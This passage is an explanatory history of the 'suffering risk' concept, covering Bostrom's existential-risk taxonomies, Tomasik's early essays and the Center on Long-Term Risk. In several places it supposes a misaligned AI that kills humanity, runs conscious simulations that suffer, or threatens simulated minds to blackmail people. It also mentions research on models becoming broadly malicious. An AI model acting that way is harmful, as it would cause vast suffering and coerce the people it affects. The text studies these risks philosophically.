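# The history of the suffering-risk concept and its reception in effective altruism

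## What is a suffering risk?

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of an event that would cause suffering on a cosmic scale. Researchers at the Foundational Research Institute (FRI), a small group attached to a Swiss charity, argued for reducing such risks in a 2016 essay. Most writing on the subject concerns the far future, when descendants of humanity, or machines that have displaced them, might settle other star systems and create far more minds than have ever lived on Earth. The risk is that a very large number of those minds would suffer badly.

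DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* gives the current definition of suffering risks as "risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts". He takes it from *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, an essay by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor for the Center on Long-Term Risk (formerly FRI). The essay dates from September 2016 and reached its present wording in August 2019. A footnote credits Brian Tomasik, an essayist on the reduction of suffering, with having "essentially coined the term" in 2013.

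That definition depends mostly on the meaning of "significant". An event qualifies if the suffering it would cause is large compared with the expected future suffering that life from Earth could affect. Expected suffering is an average across the ways the future might go, weighted by their probability. The threshold is therefore relative, not a fixed number of victims, and the comparison excludes suffering in galaxies that nobody from Earth can ever affect. DiGiovanni uses factory farming to give a sense of scale. People killed at least 10 billion land animals a year for meat from 1970 onwards, and about 70 billion in 2020, yet he describes catastrophes on the scale of an s-risk as unprecedented.

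*'S-risks'*, a 2022 profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, uses a simpler threshold of vastly more suffering than has existed on Earth so far. The choice of threshold greatly affects how likely s-risks look, so people who disagree about the odds may have different outcomes in mind. A populous enough future could meet the simpler threshold merely because a small share of its inhabitants have bad lives, and 80,000 Hours regards suffering on that scale as a real possibility. But people who talk about s-risks often mean outcomes worse than human extinction, and 80,000 Hours guesses that these are very unlikely, much less likely than extinction itself.

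### A scenario

Suppose a civilisation has spread through part of the galaxy and wants to avoid harmful encounters with other civilisations. To predict which ones it might meet, it simulates the evolution of life on a great many planets. Coarse simulations give poor forecasts, so it makes them very detailed, and past some level of detail the simulated animals may feel hunger, fear and injury, generation after generation, much as animals on Earth have. The operators could intervene to spare them, but they don't because that would take effort and make the simulation less accurate.

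In this story, which is based on one by DiGiovanni, the suffering is a by-product of a project with some other purpose, and nobody involved is cruel. DiGiovanni therefore calls the risk "incidental". The operators need not be human. Althaus and Gloor imagine a "misaligned" AI (one whose goals differ from those its designers intended) running simulations of ancestral Earths for scientific purposes, with no interest in whether anything inside them suffers.

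The scenario assumes that a computation can be conscious, which philosophers dispute. Some other s-risks don't require this assumption. Future settlers could seed lifeless planets with wild animals and leave them to predation and disease. A sadistic dictator could use advanced technology to inflict suffering. Wild animals on distant planets might already be suffering from natural causes, in which case the risk is that civilisations able to help them never do.

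### Why survival is not the same as a good future

In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk, or x-risk, as one where an adverse outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or ...". Some existential risks are extinction risks, in which humanity would die out. In the others, people would survive but never achieve much of what they could have, for instance under a permanent worldwide tyranny.

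Writers often use "existential" when they mean "extinction". Althaus and Gloor pointed out in 2016 that the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk described its subject as "human extinction-level risks". They objected that this habit leaves people imagining only two futures, in which humanity either dies out or builds a utopia. The table shows that there are at least four, and is adapted from one by ignoranceprior, Bensinger and eFish in *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research.

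| | Humanity dies out | Humanity survives |
|---|---|---|
| **Vast suffering** | A misaligned AI kills everyone, then simulates many alien civilisations whose members suffer | Humans settle the galaxy and run its economy on digital workers who suffer |
| **No vast suffering** | A misaligned AI kills everyone and creates no suffering minds | Humans settle the galaxy and flourish, or an AI keeps them as well-treated pets |

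Reducing the risk of extinction moves probability from the left-hand column to the right. Whether this improves matters depends on which row the future falls in. Althaus and Gloor compare preventing extinction to buying lottery tickets, some of which carry terrible prizes. It would also be a mistake to assume that human extinction would end suffering, which could continue if the machines keep operating (top left cell).

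S-risks overlap with existential risks, but how far depends on what one values. ignoranceprior and colleagues class s-risks as a particularly bad kind of existential risk, because intelligent life in a universe full of suffering has surely lost most of its potential. Althaus and Gloor offer a counterexample in which a future with 10³⁵ happy individuals also contains an event that creates 10²⁵ unhappy ones. The event is an s-risk because its victims outnumber everyone now alive by a factor of more than a million billion. Yet there are ten billion happy individuals for each unhappy one, and by most people's standards such a civilisation has come close to fulfilling its potential. Someone who thinks that no amount of happiness can make up for 10²⁵ miserable lives will say that it has failed.

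### The movement and the moral views

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. They tend to compare causes by how large, solvable and neglected each problem is. 80,000 Hours, an organization in the movement, uses those criteria to draw up its list of pressing problems. Althaus and Gloor argued for s-risk work in the same terms, saying that hardly anyone was doing it and that easy gains should therefore remain.

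Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. DiGiovanni separates its moral claim, that future beings matter and there may be enormous numbers of them, from its factual claim, that people today can influence those beings' lives in a predictable direction. The factual claim is easier to attack because the effects of an action may fade or reverse over centuries. Longtermists commonly reply by looking for moments of "lock-in", after which the world might stay in one state for a very long time. One example is the arrival of a powerful AI able to keep its goals fixed.

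Suffering-focused ethics is a family of moral views that give primary or particular importance to preventing suffering. Knutsson and Vinding, who both hold such views, explain in a general introduction to them that the main concern is usually severe suffering and seldom mere discomfort. Some of these views allow happiness to compensate for suffering, but only if there is much more of it. The staff of the Center on Long-Term Risk (formerly FRI) appear to hold roughly this position. They write in *About us* that they believe happiness cannot "easily" outweigh extreme suffering, which leaves open whether a large enough amount could.

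Negative utilitarianism is the suffering-focused view that we ought to minimise total suffering, and that happiness either counts for nothing or never outweighs suffering. A negative utilitarian would choose a future with no suffering, even an empty one, over a future with 10³⁵ happy individuals and some suffering.

The term "normative exchange rate" puts all these positions on one scale. It means the amount of happiness that a person thinks is needed to outweigh a given amount of suffering. Althaus and Gloor use it to state when the prevention of extinction is good by a person's own lights:

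expected future happiness ÷ expected future suffering > normative exchange rate

Two people might both expect the future to contain a hundred units of happiness for every unit of suffering, yet disagree about whether that is enough. One thinks ten units of happiness make up for one of suffering, so she wants humanity to survive. The other requires a thousand, so on this test alone he should not want humanity to survive. For a negative utilitarian, no finite ratio of happiness to suffering is high enough.

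The left-hand side of the inequality is a forecast, so people with identical values can also reach opposite conclusions. According to Althaus and Gloor, prominent effective altruists had privately put the ratio at 1,000,000 to 1, giving equal weight to extreme happiness and extreme suffering. On that forecast, the first person and the second both favour survival, as does nearly everyone less focused on suffering than the negative utilitarian. Althaus and Gloor thought the figure far too high but agreed that the ratio was probably above one.

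### The organisations

Two research groups focus mainly on s-risks, and the older one has changed its name, country and legal form. The dates below come mostly from the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency* page and Timelines' *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2013 | FRI begins, staffed by volunteers. Tomasik runs a Facebook poll to find it a name |
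| 2015 | GBS Switzerland and Effective Altruism Switzerland carry out FRI's activities. They are the forerunners of the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), its later parent organisation |
| March 2020 | EAF, by now in London, renames FRI the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) |
| 2020 | Tobias Baumann and Magnus Vinding found the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) |
| End of 2021 | CLR's operations move to an independent British charity |
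| December 2024 | EAF is in formal liquidation; it ceases operations in 2025 |

These organizations are small. FRI spent $28,422 in 2014. CLR now concentrates on advanced AI, while researchers at the Center for Reducing Suffering also develop ethical views that give priority to suffering. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker close to effective altruism and one of CLR's institutional donors, is now called Coefficient Giving.

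The Effective Altruism Foundation's *EAF/FRI are now the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR)* (2020) explained the group's change of name. The staff called the old name confusing and grandiose for a group of their size. They left "suffering" out of the new name and put it in the tagline and mission statement instead, because they had found that academics and other people outside EA tended to connect the word with direct charity or with activism on present-day causes. The announcement gave reducing s-risks as the group's focus.

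### What would count as marginalised, and what as absorbed

A neutral name for an organization that researches s-risks could suggest that the idea had lost support or that it was reaching a wider audience. Both interpretations need to be tested against evidence that could prove them wrong.

Effective altruists would have marginalised the idea of s-risks if they left it out, withheld funding from it or discouraged people from raising it. An author leaves s-risks out by surveying the threats to the long-term future without discussing them, or by mentioning them and moving on without giving a reason. Considering s-risks and ranking them low for stated reasons is not leaving them out. In 2022, for example, 80,000 Hours gave s-risks their own page and explained that it put more effort into preventing extinction partly because extinction seemed much more likely.

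Funding is harder to judge. 80,000 Hours also estimated that fewer than 50 people worldwide were working explicitly on s-risks, but a young and speculative field would be small however it was treated. Better evidence would be donors who fund related work but reject s-risk projects for reasons unrelated to their quality, or researchers who leave because nobody will fund them. Discouragement requires somebody with influence over grants, jobs or platforms to press others to keep quiet about s-risks or the moral views that often go with them. A group that chooses neutral words for its own purposes, as EAF says it did in 2020, is not an example of this unless outside pressure prompted the choice.

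The idea would count as absorbed under its own name if people outside CLR and CRS used the term, cited the texts and included s-risks in their own plans. It can also enter a field without its name, when researchers adopt a problem, method or finding but drop the label. A claim of unnamed influence needs a traceable link, such as a citation, a grant or a shared author, because people who have never heard of s-risks may well worry about cruel machines or suffering software independently.

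Staff at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) took part in the original research on "emergent misalignment", the finding that a language model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can become broadly malicious. They cared about it because a malicious AI is especially worrying from the standpoint of s-risks. CLR's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies, followed up on the work. This is CLR's own account, in a document that asks for donations. The follow-up also doesn't show that the companies share CLR's concern about s-risks, since any AI company has reasons to care about malicious models whatever it thinks of astronomical suffering. Nor would it rule out marginalisation, because a field can adopt a group's results and still leave the group short of money.

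## What did early existential-risk writing say about fates worse than extinction?

Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who defined existential risk, knew from the start that some futures might be worse than no future. He acknowledged this in a parenthesis in 2002, a footnote in 2013 and one sentence of a talk in 2014. In his main arguments in those years, he focused on the loss of a good future and mostly treated extinction as the worst possible outcome. He went further in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he described how an AI might mistreat enormous numbers of simulated people.

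### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) sorted risks by how many people they affect (personal, local or global scope) and how badly ("endurable" or "terminal" intensity). An existential risk is both global and terminal.

Bostrom called a disaster terminal if it kills its victims or irreversibly cripples them, so that they lose most of their potential to live the sort of life they aspire to. A life sentence in prison is a terminal outcome for one person, and permanent enslavement is one for a whole people. The concept therefore always included fates that people survive and suffer through, as long as those fates are permanent. Bostrom classed a Nazi-style Reich lasting ten years as globally endurable, however horrible, because humanity could eventually recover from it.

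He then divided existential risks into four classes. "Posthumanity" in the table means a future society of people with greatly enhanced minds, bodies and lifespans.

| Class | What happens | Some of Bostrom's examples | Does he describe lasting misery? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life from Earth dies out fairly suddenly | Nuclear war, an engineered virus, a badly programmed superintelligence | No, since nobody is left |
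| Crunch | Human life goes on but never develops into posthumanity | Exhausted resources, a world government that stops technological progress | No, though some crunches would surely be miserable |
| Shriek | Posthumanity arrives, but only in a very narrow form that leaves out most of what is desirable | One uploaded mind takes over, a superintelligence pursues faulty goals, a totalitarian regime rules the world | In one remark about the uploaded mind |
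| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation gradually loses nearly everything we value | Evolutionary competition, conquest by aliens | No |

In Bostrom's scenario, somebody copies a human mind onto a computer, where it is easy to enhance. The enhanced mind works out how to make itself smarter, and each version is better than the last at designing its successor. If this happens quickly, a single upload becomes superhuman while everyone else stays roughly as they were, and it can stop them from catching up. The world then reflects the preferences of one egoist, which "in a worst case scenario would be worse than worthless". Bostrom doesn't say what that worst case would look like.

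His other dystopias involve a lack of good things more than an abundance of bad ones. The totalitarian regime is bad because it realises "only a very small part of all the good things" a posthuman world could contain. As an example of a government that halts progress, he cites Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, whose citizens are mostly content and take a drug when they aren't. In the evolutionary whimper, beings who spend time on play and other unproductive hobbies lose out to beings who only work, and the winners may not be conscious at all. If so, that would be a terrible waste, but they wouldn't suffer.

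Some readers have interpreted Bostrom's superintelligence shriek as a scenario of human misery. In a popular guide to Bostrom's classes, Moore (2016) compared it to Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", a story about a computer that torments the last few humans, and took this kind of shriek to mean that the machine would make humanity miserable rather than destroy it. This reading fits the category, but Bostrom's own one-sentence entry describes only a superintelligence that takes over and implements the faulty goals it was given.

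Bostrom came closest to asking whether extinction could be preferable when he considered that humanity might choose it. In a Greek myth, Silenus tells King Midas that not existing is the better fate. If that were true, collective suicide would not be an existential disaster, so Bostrom said that his definition of a bang implicitly assumes that being alive is not worse than not existing. He thought the scenario very unlikely and moved on.

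### Counting the lives nobody lives

The same assumption mattered much more a year later in *Astronomical Waste*, where Bostrom (2003) estimated how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes our own. He put the number of stars in it at about 10¹³. He assumed that computers powered by one star could perform 10⁴² operations a second, and that simulating a human brain would take 10¹⁷ operations a second.

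10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸ human minds

If each simulated person lives for a century, then every century of delay in settling the supercluster means 10³⁸ fewer lives, or about 10²⁹ fewer per second. If software can't be a person, ten billion ordinary humans around each star would still mean a loss of over 10¹³ lives per second.

Bostrom used this to argue for caution rather than for developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, so settling them a few decades late would lose only a tiny fraction of the lives they could support, while never settling them would lose all those lives. He calculated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years (1% of a billion). He concluded that a utilitarian can simplify "Maximize expected aggregate utility!" to "Minimize existential risk!".

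All of this assumes that the future lives would be worth living. Bostrom stated the assumption openly and called it weak, meaning undemanding, because people commonly suppose that most human lives are worthwhile even now, and because a civilisation able to colonise the supercluster could probably also give its members at least minimally good lives. The second reason gives little evidence that such a civilisation would use that ability. The Center on Long-Term Risk's essay on astronomical suffering later cited factory farming, where technology has so far made things worse for the animals, as a reason to doubt that the ability is enough.

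*Astronomical Waste* did not discuss futures of negative value, but its arithmetic applies to them too. If one in every million of those 10³⁸ simulated people led a wretched life, there would be 10³² wretched lives per century, about a billion trillion times the number of humans ever born. Whether that would outweigh the good in the other lives depends on how much happiness one thinks it takes to make up for a given amount of suffering, but the amount of suffering would be very large. If most of the lives were wretched, the same calculation would be an argument against settling space.

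The argument also narrowed the idea of existential risk. Bostrom repeated the 2002 definition, with its clause about curtailed potential, but the danger he weighed against delay was the "risk of failure to colonize at all". The reign of a tyrant who filled the supercluster with miserable subjects would be an existential disaster by the 2002 definition, but the 2003 comparison leaves it out because the tyrant would not have failed to colonise. Anyone who learned the case for reducing existential risk from this paper would come away thinking mainly about survival.

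### The unexplored corner of the 2013 grid

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom redrew his grid with finer divisions. "Trans-generational" risks affect humanity for many generations, and "pan-generational" risks affect all or almost all future generations. He also replaced "terminal" with "crushing", which means causing death or a permanent and drastic fall in the quality of life.

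| Scope | Imperceptible | Endurable | Crushing | (Hellish) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Cosmic) | | | | |
| Pan-generational | A Picasso destroyed | Cultural heritage destroyed | **X: existential risk** | |
| Trans-generational | One species of beetle lost | A dark age | Ageing | |
| Global | Warming by 0.01 °C | Thinning of the ozone layer | A short-lived global tyranny | |
| Local | One more car in traffic | Recession in one country | Genocide | |
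| Personal | Loss of one hair | A stolen car | A fatal car crash | |

Bostrom put "cosmic" and "hellish" in brackets and gave no examples of either. He explained in a footnote that, on some theories of value, a person can be in a state much worse than death, such as having a horrible incurable disease, so one could "in principle" add a column for hellish severity. He said he would not explore this possibility in the article.

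The worst cell, at the top right, combines cosmic scope with hellish severity. It counts as an existential risk because Bostrom defined existential risks as *at least* pan-generational in scope and *at least* crushing in severity. In 2017 Max Daniel of FRI used this cell to explain s-risks. But in the footnote, Bostrom used "cosmic" to mean a disaster so destructive that no intelligent life could ever arise again in the part of the universe we can affect, rather than suffering spread across many galaxies.

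He also replaced the four classes of 2002 with human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realisation (humanity develops mature technology but puts it to "dismally and irremediably" poor use) and subsequent ruination (a good start goes wrong later). A future full of suffering fits most naturally under flawed realisation, but Bostrom's main examples of that class are machines that lack consciousness, minds "far less happy than they could have been", and happy minds in a world that lacks some other crucial ingredient of value. Later in the paper he describes a miserable future, but on a small scale, with a few humans eking out an existence in a wrecked ecosystem. A footnote adds that a technologically mature civilisation which failed to help suffering wild animals could also count as flawed.

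### Maxipok when some outcomes are worse than nothing

In both papers Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb called "maxipok", under which altruists should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Under this rule, extinction and a galaxy of torture chambers both count as "not OK", and it makes no difference which of them is more likely.

Suppose that one policy gives a 90% chance of an OK outcome and a 10% chance of extinction, while a second gives a 91% chance of an OK outcome, a 4% chance of extinction and a 5% chance of hell. Under maxipok, the second is better because it has the higher chance of an OK outcome. But suppose hell is as bad as the OK outcome is good, so that the OK outcome scores +100, extinction 0 and hell −100. The first policy then has an expected score of 90, and the second has a score of 91 − 5 = 86. So a person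 who gives happiness and suffering equal weight should prefer the first policy, and a person who gives suffering more weight should prefer it more strongly.

Bostrom never claimed that the rule was valid in every case. He even allowed that an existential catastrophe could be beneficial if it prevented a worse one that would otherwise certainly have occurred. Yet he usually reasoned as if extinction were the worst possible outcome. In 2002 and again in 2013, for example, he joked about "maximin", the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Since we can never completely rule out extinction, he said, maximin implies that we should all start partying as if there were no tomorrow. The joke works only if extinction is the worst case. If the worst case is hell, someone following maximin should try to avoid that instead of partying.

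### "Hyper existential catastrophe"

Bostrom (2014) stated the exception to maxipok himself in *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, a talk he gave on 9 July 2014 at Good Done Right, a conference on effective altruism at All Souls College, Oxford. On the choice between the two policies above, he said that if there were a big risk of "hyper existential catastrophe like some hell scenario", it might be right to accept slightly more existential risk to make such a catastrophe less likely.

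The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Hellish existential catastrophe* cites this talk for the phrase and gives no earlier use. It defines the term as a catastrophe that destroys humanity's long-term potential and also creates negative value on an astronomical scale. Its other source is a 2017 article on the website Arbital, where the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky adopted the adjective to name a safety proposal, "hyperexistential separation". Bostrom's phrase therefore came after the 2013 essay by Brian Tomasik that FRI's researchers credit with essentially coining "suffering risk".

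It is a little odd that Bostrom gave hell only one sentence, because the talk was about "crucial considerations", his name for ideas that would overturn our conclusions about where to direct our efforts if we took them into account. A substantial chance of hell would be one, since it could reverse the value of reducing existential risk. He went on to mention some less drastic ways maxipok might go wrong, and kept maxipok as a working assumption. He had said that it was only a starting point, and listeners had no reason to think he considered hell likely.

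### Mind crime

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, published the same year, contains his most detailed account of how the suffering might come about. He used the term "mind crime" for moral harm done inside a computer. In his example, an AI studies human psychology by simulating people, and it makes the simulations so detailed, for the sake of accuracy, that the simulated people are conscious. It observes how they react to various situations and deletes them once it has learned what it needs, much as scientists kill laboratory rats at the end of an experiment. An AI could do this to trillions of simulated people, so the victims could outnumber those of any genocide in history.

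In this scenario, the AI could wrong simulated people by killing them or by making them suffer. If it deleted someone who had led a pleasant life, it would have killed them without making them suffer. An experiment on fear or pain would make its subjects suffer even if the AI kept them running afterwards. Bostrom also thought that an AI might threaten to mistreat simulated minds to blackmail someone who cared about them, in which case any mistreatment would be intended to cause suffering.

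Bostrom had written about simulated people years before he described mind crime. One of the "bangs" in his 2002 list is that we are living in a simulation and its operators shut it down. In his calculation of astronomical waste a year later, most of the lives were simulated, and he assumed that these people would be glad to exist. Mind crime combines the two ideas. The computers that could run 10³⁸ happy minds could run miserable ones instead, and someone else would decide whether to shut them down.

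Mind crime also fits awkwardly into the category of existential risk. An AI might run cruel experiments for a year, delete the evidence and then give humanity a splendid future. Humanity would then have kept nearly all its potential, but the victims would still have suffered.

### Does the 2002 definition lump extinction together with vast suffering?

In their essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Althaus and Gloor called Bostrom's definition of existential risk "unfortunate" because it "lumps together" events that lead to vast suffering and events that lead to extinction or failed potential. They said that extinction is not the worst possible outcome under many value systems.

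Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential catastrophe covers both a permanent tyranny over billions of tormented people and a quick, painless end to the species. The shared label is a less serious problem than how little help Bostrom gave in ranking the two. He wrote in 2013 that the other three classes of existential risk are of "comparable seriousness" to extinction because they involve similarly enormous losses of value. That is reasonable for a future that merely falls short of its potential. But a hellish future loses all the value that extinction would and adds suffering. If that suffering is on the same scale as the happiness that might have been, the hellish future is twice as far below a good future as extinction is, even for someone who weights happiness and suffering equally.

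Defining existential catastrophe as a loss of potential makes it harder to see that some fates are worse than extinction, because an extinct species has no potential left and nothing can score lower on that measure. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves later examined whether to define it by loss of potential or by loss of expected value. The choice matters for s-risks because expected value can fall below zero.

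Bostrom put extinction and bad survival in separate classes in both papers, so the complaint is unfair if it means that he failed to distinguish them. In the notice of an early draft in Foresight Institute's *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, he already described existential risks as ways in which humankind could "go extinct or have its potential permanently destroyed". But he never had a class defined by suffering. A miserable future could be a crunch, a shriek or a whimper depending on how it came about, and in each case it would be grouped with futures whose inhabitants were merely less happy than they might have been.

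*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, makes nearly the opposite criticism, that Bostrom's scheme leaves out global disasters that cause mass suffering without ending humanity or permanently blocking its development. This describes the scheme correctly, since it counts a temporary disaster as endurable however many people it hurts. Althaus and Gloor made a similar point with their example of a future that contains an enormous number of unhappy beings and vastly more happy ones. Bostrom's definition includes some s-risks and excludes others because he sorted disasters by what humanity permanently loses.

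Bostrom had also noticed the loose use of "existential" that Althaus and Gloor objected to. In 2013 he observed that most discussion so far had focused exclusively on human extinction, and he offered his classification partly to correct this. But his own writing sometimes reinforced that focus. The subtitle of the 2002 paper is "Analyzing Human Extinction Scenarios and Related Hazards", and in 2013 he illustrated how badly academics neglected existential risk with a chart comparing the number of papers on "human extinction" with the numbers on dung beetles, *Star Trek* and zinc oxalate.

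## Who wrote about astronomical suffering before the term existed?

Bostrom mentioned hellish futures in asides, but Brian Tomasik made them his main subject. In December 2011, while working as a software engineer at Microsoft, Tomasik drew up a short list of ways in which settling space could multiply suffering. Over the next two years he turned the list into an essay and put the chance that settlement would increase total suffering at about 70%. He concluded that people who shared his worry should bargain with supporters of space settlement instead of fighting them.

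### Pearce, "Alan Dawrst" and Felicifia

In *The Hedonistic Imperative*, a manifesto he put online in 1995, the British philosopher David Pearce argued that biotechnology should eventually abolish suffering in humans and other animals. He also coined the phrase "cosmic rescue missions" for probes that would relieve the suffering of wild animals on other planets. Tomasik shared Pearce's concern about suffering but came to fear that advanced technology would mostly make it worse.

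Tomasik wrote to Pearce in June 2006, aged 19, with questions about the manifesto. Pearce encouraged him to start a website and soon reserved a domain for it, according to *History of This Website*, on Essays on Reducing Suffering. Until then Tomasik had been an ordinary utilitarian who considered creating new happy beings a moral priority. During 2006 he decided that happiness couldn't compare with how awful experiences like torture are, and he credits Pearce's writing and a friend with changing his mind. In 2008 he retitled the site "Essays on Reducing Suffering", partly because the word "utilitarianism" put people off and almost everyone supports reducing suffering.

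Brian Tomasik first published his site under the name "Alan Dawrst", according to *Brian Tomasik*, an article on a personal wiki. In an interview under that name, The Hoover Hog's *Worlds of Suffering* (2008), he explained that he multiplied the number of possible victims by the probability that they can suffer. The world has about 10¹⁸ insects, so even a one-in-a-million chance that insects are sentient gives an expected 10¹² suffering insects, over a hundred times the number of humans. His own guess for the probability that insects are sentient was closer to one in five.

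In the same interview he worried about "laboratory universes", which people might one day learn to create. If a random universe has any chance of containing sentient life, making infinitely many would almost surely create infinite suffering. It would create infinite happiness too, but he expected suffering to dominate, because most sentient animals are probably small creatures that produce far more offspring than can survive. This was already an argument about suffering on a cosmic scale, but a shaky one, because nobody knows whether it is possible to create universes, and there is no agreed way to compare infinite quantities.

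Tomasik accepted that tiny probabilities of enormous harm can dominate this kind of reasoning. He told the interviewer that he had tried to become a Christian because of Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward or punishment outweighs any finite loss. His later argument about space doesn't rely on tiny probabilities, because he thought the bad outcome was more likely than not.

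Tomasik tried out many of his ideas on Felicifia, a forum for utilitarians that Seth Baum started in late 2006 or early 2007. Ryan Carey and Sasha Cooper replaced it with a new version in 2008. According to the EA Forum's *Felicifia*, Toby Ord and Carl Shulman also contributed, and contributors discussed wild animal welfare and "earning to give" (taking a well-paid job in order to donate) before either became a core idea of effective altruism. According to the EA Forum's biography of Tomasik, he made the first explicit argument for earning to give in a 2006 essay.

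### How the essay grew

Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Tomasik for 80,000 Hours in 2012, had asked him for examples of futures that would involve lots of suffering. Tomasik posted three scenarios on Felicifia in an answer he dated 13 December 2011. He didn't claim they were the most probable futures, and he invited readers to add more.

Tomasik (2011) built on that list in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* and kept revising the essay until July 2019, so the version now online is a poor guide to what he thought in 2011. Two archived Felicifia posts give dates for separate passages, which show roughly when each part of the argument first appeared.

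| Date | What Tomasik had written |
|---|---|
| 13 December 2011 | Three scenarios: wild animals, simulations and suffering subroutines |
| 5–6 December 2012 | The argument that human values may not control the future, and doubts about reducing extinction risk |
| 8 December 2012 | A reply to a long rebuttal by Shulman |
| By 19 March 2013 | A 70% estimate that space settlement would be bad on balance, and a plea for alliances with its supporters |
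| 24 March 2013 | A 75% estimate that settlement would cause more suffering than it reduces, with detailed reasons |
| Later | The calculation about aliens, and a return to 70% |

The forum posts don't include the calculation about aliens. Tomasik lists a major update to the essay in October 2013, so he may have added the calculation then.

### Who would control the future?

Tomasik doubted a common assumption among people who want humanity to survive, that humans will decide what happens next. His first reason came from Bostrom. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom returned to the evolutionary "whimper" of his 2002 paper, in which competition gradually eliminates what we value. As a remedy, he suggested a "singleton", a single agent or governing structure powerful enough to control evolution.

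A singleton might still not have human values. Tomasik pointed out that it would also have to be something other than a blind optimiser, its designers would have to care more about human values than about selfish gain, and it would have to keep those values stable while it redesigned itself. He gave no figures, but the chance of meeting every requirement falls quickly as the list grows. If each of four requirements has a 70% chance of being met, given that the earlier ones are, the chance of meeting all four is only 24%.

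Bostrom had worried that the winners of such a contest might have no feelings. Tomasik added in December 2012 that they might run simulations of sentient beings, use suffering subroutines and wage war. In that case, unrestrained evolution would cause vast suffering as well as the loss of a good future. He concluded that preventing an asteroid strike or a nanotechnology disaster would mainly raise the chance of a future that nobody had chosen.

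Tomasik disagreed with people who argue that a sufficiently intelligent machine would discover the moral truth and act on it. He thought it simpler to suppose that no such truth exists. Even if it did, he said, knowing it would not be enough to make a machine act on it, since plenty of brilliant people know how farm animals suffer and eat meat anyway. His second point is stronger because it doesn't require the reader to reject moral truth.

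### Four sources of suffering

For each source Tomasik asked whether settling space might also reduce suffering of that kind.

**Wild animals.** Settlers might make other planets habitable and stock them with wildlife, or send out capsules of microbes to seed life across the galaxy. Pearce's rescue missions would instead reduce the suffering of wild animals, but Tomasik thought them less likely. Nobody has found any alien animals to rescue, most alien life might resemble bacteria or plants, and environmentalists might want to leave it alone. A capsule that starts life is easier to send than a probe that looks after it. He conceded that making a planet habitable would take thousands of years, by which time digital minds would probably matter far more.

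**Sentient simulations.** A civilisation with enormous computing power might simulate evolution on other planets, as in DiGiovanni's scenario. It might also simulate possible wars to plan for them, in enough detail for the simulated soldiers to suffer. In 2011 Tomasik's main example was descendants of humanity simulating their own history, including its death camps. Aliens might run such simulations too, and kinder humans could perhaps persuade them to stop. But humans would tend to simulate minds like their own, which are the most likely to suffer in ways we would recognise.

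A large AI system might rely on "suffering subroutines", component programs that themselves suffer. Tomasik credited this idea to Shulman in 2011. Almost any advanced AI might use such programs, and Tomasik considered it speculative that humans could persuade aliens to design theirs more humanely.

Tomasik expected that a "black swan", something nobody has thought of, might cause most future suffering. Keeping humanity going has "option value" because our descendants will know more and can stop if settling space turns out to be a mistake, but Tomasik argued that this value depends on their doing the right thing. If people discovered a huge new source of computing power, he thought, most would use it to run more minds, some of which might suffer terribly. Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz later defended reducing extinction risk in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*,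 but they agreed with him about option value. They judged it small because most of the expected harm comes from futures controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, who would make worse decisions than we would.

### What the 70% means

The figure is Tomasik's personal estimate of the chance that space settlement by humans or their descendants would cause more suffering than it reduces. It leaves out happiness and everything else of value, so someone could agree with it and still want humanity to settle the galaxy. It also doesn't measure how much suffering to expect.

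The best argument that space settlement would increase total suffering is about energy. Life on a planet's surface captures a tiny fraction of its star's light, and a civilisation that collected much more could run many times as many minds as biology does now. So even if every planet within reach were full of miserable animals, and settlers were determined to help them all, Tomasik expected settlement to increase total suffering unless suffering was exceedingly rare among the new minds. This is plausible, but it is close to saying that a larger population will contain more unhappy individuals, which few supporters of settlement would deny.

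Tomasik didn't think a rogue AI would be an exception. In a standard thought experiment, a "paperclip maximiser" destroys humanity and turns everything it can reach into paperclips, which can't suffer. He answered that a machine that capable would also want to do science, perhaps by experimenting on sentient creatures, and would need intelligent robots to maintain its factories. Some such machines might cause much more suffering than an AI with humane goals, and others less.

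Shulman's December 2012 rebuttal made Tomasik more optimistic about the balance of happiness and suffering, but it didn't change his priorities. Tomasik replied that he would want thousands of years of happy life in return for one minute of burning at the stake, which is about a billion minutes of happiness for each minute of burning. He thought the expected amounts of future happiness and suffering were probably within a few orders of magnitude of each other, so no realistic forecast would include enough happiness to meet that ratio.

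In 2012 Shulman also argued in a blog post that a given amount of energy could produce as much pleasure as pain. If so, a civilisation that wanted happy minds could make them with no more energy than miserable ones would require. Knutsson (2017) accepted that future beings might feel both pleasure and pain more intensely than humans do, and focused his reply on Shulman's claims about energy and symmetry.

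### Would aliens be worse?

If humanity stays on Earth, crueller aliens might settle the same region of space instead. Tomasik worked out how likely this would have to be for settlement from Earth to be the lesser evil.

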